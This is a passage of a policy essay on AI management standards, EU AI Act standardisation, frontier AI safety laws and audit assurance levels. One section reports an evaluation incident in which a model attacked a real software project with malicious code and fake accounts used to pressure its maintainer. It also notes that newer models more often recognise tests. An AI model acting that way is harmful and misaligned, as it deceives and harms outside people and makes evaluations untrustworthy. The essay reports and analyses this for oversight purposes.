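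Expected regulation and market demand are therefore the best-documented motives. Known harms influenced the list of topics, but no particular harm appears to have started the work. Alarm over chatbots could not have started it, because OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, more than two years after the project began. The standard was not reactive, but it was only partly anticipatory, because some of the listed harms had already happened and the proposers also wanted to make AI easier to sell.

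### What an organisation has to do

The organisation first decides which of its activities the management system will cover, and its top managers adopt an AI policy. It then sets its own criteria for which risks are acceptable. For each AI system or group of systems, it works out what could go wrong, how likely that is and how serious the consequences would be, and compares the result with those criteria. In a separate impact assessment, it considers how the system could affect individuals, groups and societies, including through foreseeable misuse.

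Next, the organisation chooses its controls. An annex offers 38, according to Sigman's *ISO 42001* (2025), a guide by an auditor at the American firm Schellman. The organisation may leave out any control if it can justify doing so, and may add its own. It records these choices in a "statement of applicability". Managers must then approve the plan and accept whatever risk remains. After that, the organisation must monitor its system, audit itself, and correct the cause of any failure to meet a requirement.

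Much of this comes from a template. ISO/IEC's *Information technology* (2023), the standard itself, uses the same clause numbers, headings and core wording as ISO's management system standards for quality, security and privacy. The statement of applicability comes from ISO/IEC 27001, the information security standard that many software customers already ask for. The odd requirement to determine whether climate change is relevant to the organisation's AI management also comes from the template, and ISO added the same sentence to its other management system standards in 2024.

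Because ISO/IEC 42001 copies an existing template, a company with an ISO/IEC 27001 certificate can reuse its procedures for internal audits and incident response, and can schedule the audits for both standards together. The template also helps explain how SC 42 finished a standard for such a new technology in little more than three years, but not why it started when it did, since the template had already been available for years.

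### Auditing a hiring tool

NSAI, Ireland's national standards body, sets the length of a certification audit by counting the staff involved in the AI's life cycle and then adjusting for factors such as sensitive uses. For example, a company that sells software for ranking job applicants might ask for an audit of the team that builds and maintains its model. If the staff count gave a base of eight days and the sensitivity of hiring added 25%, the audit would take ten days.

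In the first stage, which typically lasts a day or two, the auditor reads the company's documents to see whether the company is ready for the next stage. Suppose the impact assessment considers the employers who buy the software but not the applicants it rejects. The auditor points this out, and the company rewrites the assessment.

The second stage usually takes one to three weeks. The auditor interviews staff and looks for evidence that they follow the procedures. The company's rules require a bias test before each release, so the auditor picks several releases and asks for the results. One release has no result, and the engineers say they were in a hurry and the release software let them skip the test. This is a "nonconformity", and the company must fix the cause as well as run the missing test. The company changes the software so that nobody can release a model without a test result,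 and the certifier issues a certificate.

The certificate lasts three years, with shorter audits after the first and second years. Once certified, a company that used to skip bias tests under pressure no longer can.

But suppose the model recommends 30% of the men who apply and 20% of equally qualified women. The women's rate is:

20 ÷ 30 ≈ 67% of the men's rate

The company has decided that any figure above 60% is acceptable. The model passes the company's test, so the auditor sees a passing result and nothing needs correcting. A rival that set its limit at 80%, the rule of thumb in American employment guidelines from 1978, would have had to fix the same model, yet both companies could hold the same certificate. Where a law sets a limit, the auditor could object to a looser one, because the company must commit in its policy to meeting applicable requirements, but most of what a general-purpose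 model does has no such legal limit.

### What a certificate establishes about a model

The certificate is evidence that somebody at the company is responsible for AI risks, that the company assesses those risks consistently, and that an outsider has checked this. It does not show that the model is accurate, unbiased or hard to misuse. CEPA, a Washington think tank, makes this point about ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, although it also calls the certificate AI's "first global trust mark". CEPA's list of certified companies includes OpenAI, Anthropic, Amazon's cloud business and IBM. Some certificates, including Google's and Microsoft's, cover only parts of the company's AI work, so customers have to check whether the certificate covers the product they are buying.

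ISO/IEC 42001 also sets no limit on a model's capabilities and no maximum level of risk. A developer could train a model that helps novices make weapons and keep its certificate, as long as it assessed the danger and its managers accepted the remaining risk. In aviation, regulators rather than manufacturers decide how rare a catastrophic failure must be. ISO/IEC 42001 defines risk as the "effect of uncertainty", which can be good or bad, and lets each organisation adopt a version of that definition suited to its own context.

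The requirement to assess likelihood is similarly loose. An organisation must estimate the "realistic likelihood" of a risk "where applicable", using a method that can give consistent and valid results. A good auditor would have asked AECL how it arrived at one chance in 100 billion that the Therac-25 would select the wrong energy. But a developer estimating the chance of a kind of misuse that has never happened may have no better data than AECL had, and the auditor would have no independent figure to check the estimate against.

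Another weakness is that the audits happen only once a year. A developer that released a new model every two months would release about six between audits. The auditor could check whether the developer had assessed all six, but only after customers had used most of them for months.

### Who certifies the certifiers

Anyone can issue a certificate, and one organisation claimed to be the first with an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate before the final standard was published. Sigman says this caused a lot of confusion. He advises companies to use an accredited certifier. The accreditation body reviews the certifier's methods and staff, watches it carry out an audit, and repeats the process every year. The advice is sound, although Sigman's employer sells these audits.

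In 2025, ISO and IEC published ISO/IEC 42006, a standard for certifiers. It adds to the general rules for auditing management systems and is meant to support "competence, consistency and reliability", according to iTeh Standards' *ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42*. An auditor who understands passwords and firewalls may not know what to ask about training data. Certifiers had already been issuing ISO/IEC 42001 certificates for some time before the new standard was published.

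In January 2026 Britain's accreditation service accredited BSI as the first certifier in its scheme for the standard. In March BSI (2026) announced that the American accreditation board had also accredited it. With an earlier Dutch accreditation, this made BSI the first certifier accredited by all three countries' bodies. BSI and Ireland's NSAI are also their countries' national standards bodies and members of SC 42, so they have a say in the text of a standard and then charge companies for audits against it. This gives them useful expertise, but also a commercial reason to prefer a standard that many organisations can pass.

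A reliable count of certificates is hard to find. In BSI's announcement, 26% of organisations report "taking steps to align" with the standard. That could mean anything from buying a copy to passing an audit, so the figure is almost no help in estimating how many have a certificate. CEPA names six large companies but gives no total.

Evidence that certification improves outcomes is even scarcer, and the most encouraging comes from environmental management. In 2005 the political scientists Matthew Potoski and Aseem Prakash found that American factories certified to ISO 14001, the environmental management standard, had reduced their pollution more than other factories. ISO 14001 does not set pollution limits either, so a management system standard can apparently change results without specifying them. But the study relied on the toxic emissions data that American factories must report to the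 government, and AI developers publish no equivalent record of the harm their models cause. After workshops in 2022, CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, recommended that the US government support test facilities for checking whether AI standards work.

Customers have started to require certificates anyway. Sigman reports that Microsoft requires one from some suppliers with high-risk uses of AI. The requirement is contractual, as with SOC 2, and carries the same risk of box-ticking.

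### Why the European standards ran late

The AI Act sorts AI systems by risk. Its "high-risk" group includes software for hiring and AI used as a safety component in products such as lifts. Providers of these systems must manage risks, keep records, and make the systems suitably accurate and robust. The Act describes these duties in general terms and leaves the detail to harmonised standards, which European standards bodies write at the European Commission's request. The standards are voluntary, but authorities must presume that a company following them meets the corresponding parts of the law. This presumption applies only once the Commission has published a reference to the standard in the EU's Official Journal.

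On 22 May 2023, the Commission asked the standards bodies CEN and CENELEC for the standards, according to the European Ombudsman's *How the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*. It wanted them by April 2025. The bodies missed that deadline and a second one in August 2025, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline its research service updated in October 2026.

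The schedule was probably unrealistic from the start. It allowed 23 months for a whole set of standards, whereas SC 42 had needed at least 39 for ISO/IEC 42001 alone, even though it had a template to copy. The first European standard eventually took about 38 months from the Commission's request, which suggests that such work takes about that long. The drafters also had to begin while legislators were still changing the law, because the Commission made its request 14 months before the Act appeared in the Official Journal.

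They also could not just adopt the international standard. Article 17 of the Act lists what a high-risk provider's quality management system must contain, and BSI (2026) said in a webinar that existing standards did not match the list. For example, a provider needs a strategy for complying with the Act, including how it will have each system assessed. BSI found nothing on this in ISO/IEC 42001 or in ISO 9001, the general standard for quality management.

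In October 2025 CEN and CENELEC sent out a draft, *Artificial intelligence* (2025), for comment. They also adopted emergency measures that let them publish a draft directly if it passed its first vote, as Longterm Wiki's *prEN 18286 (QMS) enters public enquiry* describes. They published the resulting standard, EN 18286, in July 2026. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) called it the first standard in support of the Act. The Commission's decision to recognise it took effect on 14 October, according to Digital Policy Alert (2026).

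EN 18286 follows the EU AI Act much more closely than ISO/IEC 42001 does. It applies to providers of AI systems rather than to any organisation that uses AI, and BSI calls it "regulation-born" because its structure follows Article 17 of the Act. The two standards also define risk differently. ISO/IEC 42001 allows an organisation to treat a business opportunity as a kind of risk, but a provider can't do that under the Act, which defines risk as the probability of harm combined with its severity.

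Yet EN 18286 is also about how a company organises its work. The standards the Commission requested on accuracy, robustness and human oversight were still under development in October 2026. They are probably harder to write, because a committee has to agree on how to measure a system's performance across very different uses. The company with the hiring tool could therefore get the presumption of conformity for its quality management but would have no harmonised standard for how well the tool must work.

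CEPA expects many companies to adopt both standards, ISO/IEC 42001 for customers around the world and EN 18286 for European law, but warns that small suppliers may struggle with the cost. The labels may also cause confusion. SIST's *Information technology* (2026) shows that ISO/IEC 42001 is now a European standard too, with "EN" in front of its name. That does not make it a harmonised standard under the Act, and it gives no presumption of compliance.

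### Who writes the European rules

The campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory argues in *Bias baked in* (2025) that the technology industry dominates the European standards bodies working on AI. It objects that companies are writing, behind closed doors, the rules for their own products, including rules meant to protect fundamental rights. The group complained to the European Ombudsman, who investigates maladministration in EU institutions. On 27 November 2026 the Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, asked the European Commission to make the development of these standards more transparent (European Ombudsman, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026).

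Aircraft manufacturers helped write DO-178, and outsiders would have struggled to write it without them, so industry involvement does not by itself discredit a standard. But the FAA then had to approve the aircraft, whereas most providers of hiring software and similar systems will assess their own compliance with the AI Act. Who wrote the rules matters more when nobody else checks the product before it goes on sale. Engineers may also be poor judges of how much discrimination is tolerable, which is a political question even if a committee expresses the answer as a percentage.

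### The postponement

The high-risk duties were due to start applying on 2 August 2026. With almost none of the standards ready, the EU amended the Act to delay them, through a law called the Digital Omnibus on AI. The law entered into force on 27 July, six days before the deadline, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). For the uses that the Act lists, such as hiring, the duties now apply from 2 December 2027, a delay of 16 months. For AI in products that already have their own safety laws, they apply from 2 August 2028, 12 months after the original date of 2 August 2027.

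The European Parliament's researchers cite the missing standards as one reason for the change, along with problems in setting up national authorities. Without the delay, companies would have had to guess what "accurate" or "robust" means and might have had to redo the work later. This is a reasonable case for waiting, but the standards were always optional, so the duties could have applied without them. The postponement also sets an awkward precedent. If a law waits for its standards, the bodies that write them can delay it by being slow, and some of the experts on those bodies have an incentive to do so because they work for companies that the law would bind. The missed deadlines themselves have more ordinary explanations.

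The same amendment added a ban that did not depend on any standard. Since 2 December 2026 the Act has prohibited "nudification" apps, which turn photographs of real people into fake nudes. The Commission's original proposal, from November 2025, did not include this ban. It was added after Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, produced large numbers of sexualised images of real people without their consent around New Year 2026. Campaigners had worried about these apps for years, so a ban might have come eventually, but the timing strongly suggests that it was a reaction to the Grok images. The EU quickly added this rule against a widely seen harm in the same amendment that postponed duties meant to prevent less visible ones.

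### Three dates, two readings

| | ISO/IEC 42001 | EN 18286 |
|---|---|---|
| Work began | Preparatory study in October 2019; project by September 2020 | Requested in May 2023 |
| Text completed | December 2023 | July 2026 |
| Became compulsory | Never by law in the EU; by contract for some Microsoft suppliers by May 2025 | Optional, but the duties behind it apply from December 2027 and August 2028 |
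| Revised | Not yet | Not yet |

Neither text followed a disaster, so both count against the strong form of the belief. The mandates also count against the weak form if the AI Act was not a reaction to an incident. The most plausible candidate for such an incident is the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which the tax authority wrongly accused thousands of parents of fraud, partly with the help of a risk-scoring algorithm. The Dutch government resigned over it in January 2021, three months before the Commission proposed the Act. But the Commission had already set out the idea of special requirements for high-risk AI in a white paper in February 2020, so the scandal did not produce the idea, though it may have won the proposal some votes.

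European legislators made the duties compulsory without a disaster and then had to wait for the standards, which is the reverse of what the weak form predicts.

On a favourable reading of this record, AI has its standards unusually early. Hundreds of experts have agreed on a common vocabulary and a list of controls, certifiers have trained auditors, and large developers have let outsiders examine how they manage risk. After a serious incident, SC 42 could add a specific requirement to ISO/IEC 42001, and certified companies would have to adopt it or eventually lose their certificates. The card industry improved PCI DSS this way.

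The less favourable reading is that SC 42 only filled in a template, and could finish early because it left the difficult decisions, above all how much risk is too much, to the companies that would seek certificates. On this view, the standard will set real limits only after an incident shows which ones it should have contained. Until then, the certificates may reassure customers who would otherwise have asked harder questions, as SAS 70 reports did.

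The second reading fits the text of ISO/IEC 42001 better. The standard is flexible enough to apply to a bank, a hospital and a chatbot developer, but that flexibility means it cannot be used to determine whether a given model is safe enough. An incident may not be the only thing that could change this. Tests can also show where a limit should be, as penetration tests did for the Orange Book, and SC 42 is working on a series of standards for testing AI.

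ISO/IEC JTC 1's *SC 42 Business Plan 2025* (2025) suggests that progress will be slow. SC 42 had 61 active projects in September 2025, including a new one on how to report AI incidents. The group responsible for ISO/IEC 42001 planned to consider within three years whether its existing standards need revising. Another group listed a "potential AGI related topic" for 2030 or later, where AGI means artificial general intelligence, or AI that can do most of what people can. Governments and developers have created separate rules and audits for catastrophic risks without waiting for SC 42.

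## Rules and audits for catastrophic risks from frontier AI

The first rules about catastrophic risks from AI were promises by the companies that build it. In September 2023 Anthropic, which makes Claude, published a policy listing the dangerous abilities it would test for and the safeguards it would need before going further. OpenAI and Google DeepMind soon published similar frameworks. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised not to develop or release a model if they could not keep its risks below limits they set themselves.

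The EU and three American states have since written parts of these frameworks into law. They did so before any AI system was known to have caused a disaster on the scale the laws address.

### The EU code of practice

The EU's AI Act sets separate duties for developers of general-purpose models such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude. The strictest apply to models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes a model has if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. Developers of these models must assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. The Act gives little detail on how to meet these duties, so the European Commission appointed independent experts to draft a code of practice, which it published on 10 July 2025.

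The code is voluntary, as its drafters stress in a statement on ArtificialIntelligenceAct.eu. Developers that sign can use it to show that they comply with the Act, while those that refuse must show compliance another way. Most large Western developers signed. Meta refused, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security.

The Safety and Security chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) singles out four risks: cyberattacks, large-scale manipulation of people, loss of control over the model, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A developer must decide in advance how much of each risk is acceptable, test the model against that limit, and send the results to the European Commission's AI Office.

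A developer must also bring in independent outside evaluators. Some people wanted to drop this duty during drafting, but it was kept, according to Technology's Legal Edge's *European Union publishes its General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025). The developer can skip the outside evaluation if its model is "similarly safe" to one that already complies, or if no qualified evaluator can be found. The second exemption is realistic because few people can do this work, but specialists are likely to be scarcest for the newest abilities, which most need outside evaluation.

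As with ISO/IEC 42001, the developer sets its own limit for acceptable risk, but here an official can object. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine developers of general-purpose models up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. CSET suggested that the safety chapter might also shape expectations outside Europe, as a minimum standard of practice.

### California and New York

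California's SB 53 was the first American law on frontier AI safety. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025, a year after vetoing a stricter bill, and it took effect on 1 January 2026, according to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025). It covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU's threshold. Most of its duties apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million.

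The law defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping the control of its developer or user. The definition excludes harm that builds up one user at a time, however many people it affects.

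*California SB 53* (AGORA, 2025) requires large developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, and a report on each new model at release. Every three months or so, they must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of the risks from models they use internally. They have 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger, and they may not punish safety staff who report serious dangers.

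The most important clause makes it a violation for a large developer to break its own framework. The state can enforce what the company has promised for as long as the promise stands, but it does not set how safe a model must be. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, which is 0.01% of revenue for a company with $10 billion in revenue. The EU could fine the same company $300 million.

SB 53 does not require outside assessment. A developer must describe its approach to using third parties and report how far they were involved, but it could apparently comply by reporting that they had no involvement. In 2025 a California State Assembly committee added annual audits to the bill, starting in 2030 to give the auditing industry time to grow, but the enacted law does not include them.

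New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, uses the same thresholds and the same definition of catastrophic risk. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version on 27 March 2026, according to the law firm Wiley Rein's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). Developers have 72 hours to report an incident instead of 15 days. The law also creates an office in the state's financial regulator that charges developers for its costs and can write further rules. From 2028 the office must report every year on the incidents it has reviewed and recommend any changes to the law, according to the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*.

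### Illinois makes audits compulsory

On 6 July 2026 Illinois became the first state to require frontier developers to hire an outside auditor every year, as Levi, Ridgway and colleagues explain in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). The audits start on 1 January 2028. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) confirms that neither California nor New York requires such audits.

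The rules for auditors address several problems also seen with SOC 2. Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, the auditor and the developer cannot have a financial interest in each other, and the auditor's fee cannot depend on the result. The auditor must employ or contract people who understand frontier model safety, and must see unredacted versions of everything the developer publishes under the law. The lead auditor signs a report describing the methods, any material failures to comply and the company's internal controls. The developer must publish a redacted copy within 30 days.

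The developer still chooses and pays the auditor. It can require the auditor to read sensitive documents on the developer's premises and can forbid note-taking. The clause on state access lets the developer redact even the copy it gives the attorney general.

The larger limitation is that the audit checks companies against their own standards, as *Show Your Work* (2026), from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, points out. Suppose one developer promises to withhold any model that gives a novice significant help in making a pathogen, and another promises only to "consider appropriate measures". If both released such a model, the auditor would report a material failure for the first developer but could pass the second. An annual audit will expose broken promises, but it also gives companies a reason to promise less.

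California Governor Gavin Newsom signed two laws on who may audit AI companies on 9 September 2026, according to Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026). SB 813 sets criteria for recognising independent verification organisations. AB 1405 creates a public registry of auditors by 1 January 2029 and bars unregistered people from auditing an AI company's compliance with state law after that. As Xinhua describes them, the laws don't require any developer to hire an auditor. OpenAI supported both. The Business Software Alliance, an industry group, objected that California was setting up its own regime while national and international standards were still developing.

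| | EU AI Act and code | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training threshold (operations) | 10²⁵ | 10²⁶ | 10²⁶ | 10²⁶ |
| Revenue threshold for full duties | None | $500 million | $500 million | $500 million |
| Deadline for reporting incidents | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Outside assessment | Model evaluation, with two exemptions | None required | None required | Annual audit of compliance |
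| Maximum fine | 3% of turnover or €15 million | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million |
| Start | Duties August 2025; fines August 2026 | January 2026 | January 2027 | Audits January 2028 |

### What prompted these laws

In SB 53's opening findings, legislators justify the law by citing an expert report that the governor had commissioned and testimony about advances in what models can do. They write that AI "could have capabilities that pose catastrophic risks", and name no incident. New York's findings use nearly the same words. The EU also responded to advances in capability rather than to an accident. The Commission's original proposal for the AI Act, from April 2021, had no rules for general-purpose models, and legislators added them after the successful launch of ChatGPT showed how capable such models were becoming.

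The Illinois case is less clear. The bill's House sponsor, Daniel Didech, said that the country had already seen "the first AI-inspired mass shooting" and an attack that used AI against a municipal water utility, according to PYMNTS's *Illinois Governor Signs AI Safety Regulation Requiring Yearly LLM Audits*. These events may have won votes, but neither obviously fits the law's definition of catastrophic risk. Annual audits had also been proposed earlier, in the California bill that Newsom vetoed in 2024 and again in the 2025 committee draft of SB 53.

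These mandates were therefore mainly anticipatory, which is evidence against the weak form of the belief. They are also fairly mild, since the state laws mostly require disclosure and many developers were already publishing frameworks. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) defends disclosure as the right place to start because the technology changes faster than detailed rules can. The Orange Book supports that view, since it was written around shared mainframes just before computing moved away from them. But disclosure helps only if someone can check whether it is true.

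### What a frontier audit would cover

Much of the evidence about a model's safety is confidential, often for good reason. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) conclude that published reports can never be enough by themselves. They propose that outside auditors examine confidential information, check the developer's safety and security claims, and judge its practices against the relevant standards.

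They accept part of the common belief about incidents, writing that many industries brought in rigorous oversight only after disasters. Their ultimate aim for AI is large gains in safety "without catastrophe as a necessary catalyst". Several of them work for organisations that would carry out such audits, including METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, so they have both experience of the work and an interest in the proposal.

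The audits would cover deliberate misuse, unintended behaviour by the system, information security, and social harms such as emotional dependence on a chatbot. Brundage and colleagues checked this list against the 300 most recent cases in the AI Incident Database. It covered all of them except those that did not involve frontier AI, such as self-driving car incidents, and those that did little harm. They judge that the EU code fully covers the first three categories and partly covers social harms, while SB 53 and the RAISE Act fully cover only information security and leave out social harms.

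The auditor would examine the whole company, because a test of one product can be accurate and still mislead. Suppose an auditor confirms that a developer's public chatbot refuses to help with hacking, but the company's engineers use another version that never refuses and can change the company's own code. If someone stole that version, or it malfunctioned, it could do far more damage than the chatbot, but the audit would not have covered it. The chatbot could also become less safe a week after the audit if the company connected it to a new tool or loosened a filter.

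Auditors would test models and also examine how a company makes decisions and uses its computing hardware. A large amount of unexplained computing might mean the company had trained a model without telling them. Audit conclusions would lapse automatically when their assumptions stopped being true, so a company could not rely on last year's report if its system had since changed in ways that mattered to the audit.

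### Four levels of assurance

An AI audit could involve three weeks of testing a chatbot or three years of work inside the company that makes it. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to distinguish such audits. They describe their cost estimates as very uncertain.

| Level | Time and cost | What auditors examine | What they could still miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months; $300,000–600,000 | Several versions of one system, with some internal information about it | Gaps between documents and practice; undisclosed systems; any deliberate concealment |
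| AAL-2, moderate | Months; about $1 million or more | Main systems in more depth, plus logs, safety documents, records of decisions and staff interviews | Problems outside the sample; hidden training runs; sophisticated fraud |
| AAL-3, high | Several years; several million dollars a year | Any system or decision, including the internals of every model, with continuous monitoring | Deception that compromises the monitoring; tampered hardware |
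| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; several million dollars a year | The same, plus tamper-evident records, hardware checks and surprise inspections by separate teams | Methods of evasion that nobody has thought of |

At AAL-1, an auditor might conclude that three weeks of testing found no evidence that a model could reliably help with novel cyberattacks. At AAL-2, the auditor could repeat the company's tests and confirm that it followed its release procedure. Both levels can catch mistakes and carelessness, but both depend on the company not actively deceiving the auditor. Boeing concealed information about its MCAS software from the FAA, and an AAL-2 auditor could miss concealment of that kind.

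AAL-4 would have to work even against a company or government determined to cheat. Brundage and colleagues compare it to arms control, and suggest that the United States and China might need it to verify an agreement on AI safety.

"Frontier AI Auditing", a January 2026 paper, described AI Assurance Level 1 (AAL-1) as the peak of current practice and recommended it as a minimum for all frontier AI. It called for the most advanced developers to reach AAL-2 soon and estimated that AAL-2 could be ready by mid-2026. AAL-3 and AAL-4 were not yet feasible. With heavy investment, AAL-3 might be possible in early 2027 and AAL-4 in late 2027, though both dates were uncertain.

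In Illinois, a developer that skips its compulsory audit faces a fine of at most $1 million the first time, roughly what an AAL-2 audit would cost by their estimates. The $3 million maximum for later violations is only a slightly better deterrent for a company earning billions.

### Evaluators inside the companies

In December 2025 most outside evaluators saw no more of a model than an ordinary user did. They typically tested it once, under a confidential contract, and relied on the company's goodwill for access. Brundage and colleagues thought METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, had carried out one of the first AAL-1 audits when it reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by its models.

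METR's access has since grown. In *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026), Anthropic announced that it had given six METR staff access similar to an employee's. It compared them to the examiners whom regulators station inside large banks. Anthropic cannot veto METR's reports, but it can require narrow redactions. Anthropic's other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

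OpenAI followed in November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each assessor works within an agreed scope and publishes its own findings. OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask to delay publication.

Judging by access alone, Anthropic's arrangement looks closer to AAL-2 than AAL-1. People who work inside a company for months can compare its documents with what its staff do, which outsiders can't. But the comparison with bank examiners is too generous, since examiners work for the government and have a legal right to be there, while METR is there because Anthropic agreed to it.

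It is reasonable to let developers redact reports, since details about how to defeat a model's safeguards could help an attacker. But readers cannot tell whether a redacted paragraph contained a trade secret or the worst finding. SB 53 requires developers to describe and justify redactions in the documents it makes them publish, as far as they safely can. A similar rule would make voluntary reports more credible, especially if the evaluator also stated whether the redactions affected its conclusions. Delays matter most just before a release, when a report could still affect someone's decision to use the model.

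### A test that reached a real software project

Testing can itself cause an incident. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, was assessing the hacking skills of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5. The institute had switched on internet access, and the model's safeguards against hacking were off. The model submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer. The institute says no harm resulted.

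Two investigations followed in October. *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident*, from the institute, replayed the scenario and varied the details. Telling the model that its target was a real, unrelated person did not make it attack less often. Yet when the researchers asked it separately, the model often said that such an attack would be harmful. This suggests that the problem was more than a misunderstanding about whether the target was real. Anthropic's own assessment called the conduct "a severe form of dishonesty".

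Newer Claude models attacked less often in the replays, but their outputs also more often described the situation as a test. This makes the improvement hard to interpret, because a model that behaves well because it has detected a test may behave differently with a real target.

The institute and Anthropic investigated and published the results, much as the aviation industry does after a near miss. But the American laws would probably not have required anyone to report the incident. Their definition of a critical safety incident covers death, injury and catastrophic harm, none of which occurred. It also covers a model that deceives its own developer to get around controls, but Mythos 5 had deceived an outsider. These laws will need a broader definition if regulators are to learn anything from them before a catastrophe.

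No new law or standard can be traced to the incident so far. Anthropic announced METR's wider access in the same month as the investigations, but the timing alone is poor evidence of a connection.

### The ban that followed the Grok images

The EU's ban on "nudification" apps is much easier to trace to an incident, Grok's mass production of sexualised images around New Year 2026. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated from a sample that Grok had produced about three million of these images in 11 days, including some 23,000 that appeared to show children. The group did not check how many were edits of real photographs, so the number of victims is unknown.

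On 26 January the European Commission opened an investigation under the EU's law on online platforms into X, the social network where users had made the images. The Digital Omnibus later introduced the ban, and the Commission confirmed in *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying* (December 2026) that it was in effect. The ban also covers AI-generated images of child sexual abuse, and violations carry the AI Act's highest fines, up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover.

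The ban was reactive and took effect just 11 months after the incident. The case had several features that Balleisen associated with significant change after a crisis, including identifiable victims, an obvious culprit and a story that needed no technical explanation. Legislators also had a bill in progress to which they could attach the ban.

On 18 December 2025, days before the flood of Grok images, the British government had already announced plans to outlaw nudification tools.

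The rules on catastrophic risk had not prepared anyone for sexual images, which are not among the four risks that the EU code singles out and fall outside the American definition entirely. Officials who write rules before an incident have to guess which harm will come first, and these officials had concentrated on weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. Missing this harm does not make those risks less serious, but it is a reason to keep the list open to additions.

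### Promises that a company can withdraw

Anthropic's policy originally included a promise to pause if its models became more dangerous than its safeguards could handle. In February 2026 the company removed its commitment to pause unilaterally. It argued mainly that a pause by one careful developer could make the world less safe, because less careful ones would carry on and set the pace. It also said that tests often could not show whether a model had crossed a danger threshold, and that no company could achieve the strongest security measures without help from governments, which had been slow to act.

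Instead of making that promise, Anthropic now separates what it will do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do. It publishes a safety roadmap and regular risk reports, and outsiders review some of the reports.

The argument about competitors is serious. If one of five racing companies stops, the other four may still build the dangerous model, and the one that stopped will have less influence over how they do it. But this was just as true in 2023, when Anthropic made the promise, hoping that rivals would match its policy and that governments would turn it into law. A company in a race also has a financial reason to find the argument convincing, and outsiders can't tell how close the old policy had come to forcing a pause.

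OpenAI had already allowed for the same problem in April 2025, when it said it might relax its own requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. If several developers have such a clause, the least careful of them can set the standard for the others.

SB 53 was in force when Anthropic changed its policy, but the law lets a developer weaken its framework at any time, as long as it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. Anthropic had also written a separate framework to comply with SB 53 and kept its older policy as a voluntary document, so California may never have been able to enforce that policy's promise to pause.

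A law that binds every developer would answer Anthropic's objection, because nobody would fall behind by obeying it. The state laws do not go that far, since they let each company write its own limits, and they punish violations only with fines. According to the law firm Wilson Sonsini, Illinois will accept a federal standard in place of its own rules if that standard includes equivalent audits and risk assessments. Congress has not passed one. The closest to such a law is in the EU, where the Commission has been able since August 2026 to demand that a developer restrict a dangerous model or withdraw it from the European market, regardless of the developer's own policy.

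## Can standards for catastrophic risks wait for incidents?

The European Commission can order a dangerous AI model off the market, but to prevent a disaster it has to do so beforehand. It will then have much less evidence than the card companies, which had years of fraud to study.

The argument that AI regulators cannot wait for evidence from incidents is that a catastrophe involving frontier AI might meet none of the conditions for learning from harm. Losses have to be survivable and frequent enough to study, investigators have to be able to learn something about large losses from small ones, and new rules have to arrive before the next serious loss. If the first catastrophe is not survivable, nobody will be left to write a better rule, or nobody will be in a position to enforce it. Failing any of the other conditions makes learning harder.

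### Mistakes that nobody can learn from

The philosopher Nick Bostrom made this argument in *Existential Risks* (2002), long before frontier models existed. He defined existential risks as threats that could wipe out intelligent life from Earth or permanently ruin its prospects. He wrote that people had learned to manage epidemics, car accidents and industrial disasters by trial and error, because these had happened many times and humanity had always survived them. He called this reactive approach "unworkable" for existential risks, since there would be "no opportunity to learn from errors". He wanted governments to look for new threats in advance and accept the burden of preventing them.

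Bostrom's example of the first such risk created by humans is the 1945 test of the first atomic bomb. Some physicists had worried that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere. This was physically impossible, but he still counts it as a risk because people have to decide based on what they know at the time. The physicists addressed the worry with calculations based on a well-tested theory of nuclear reactions. AI developers have no comparable theory for predicting what a new model will do.

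Bostrom's logic is hard to fault, but it applies only to disasters that no one could learn from afterward. The thresholds in American state laws on frontier AI start at just over 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage, and a country can recover from that and investigate. For disasters of this size, the case for acting early is the usual one, that too many people may die in the incident we would learn from.

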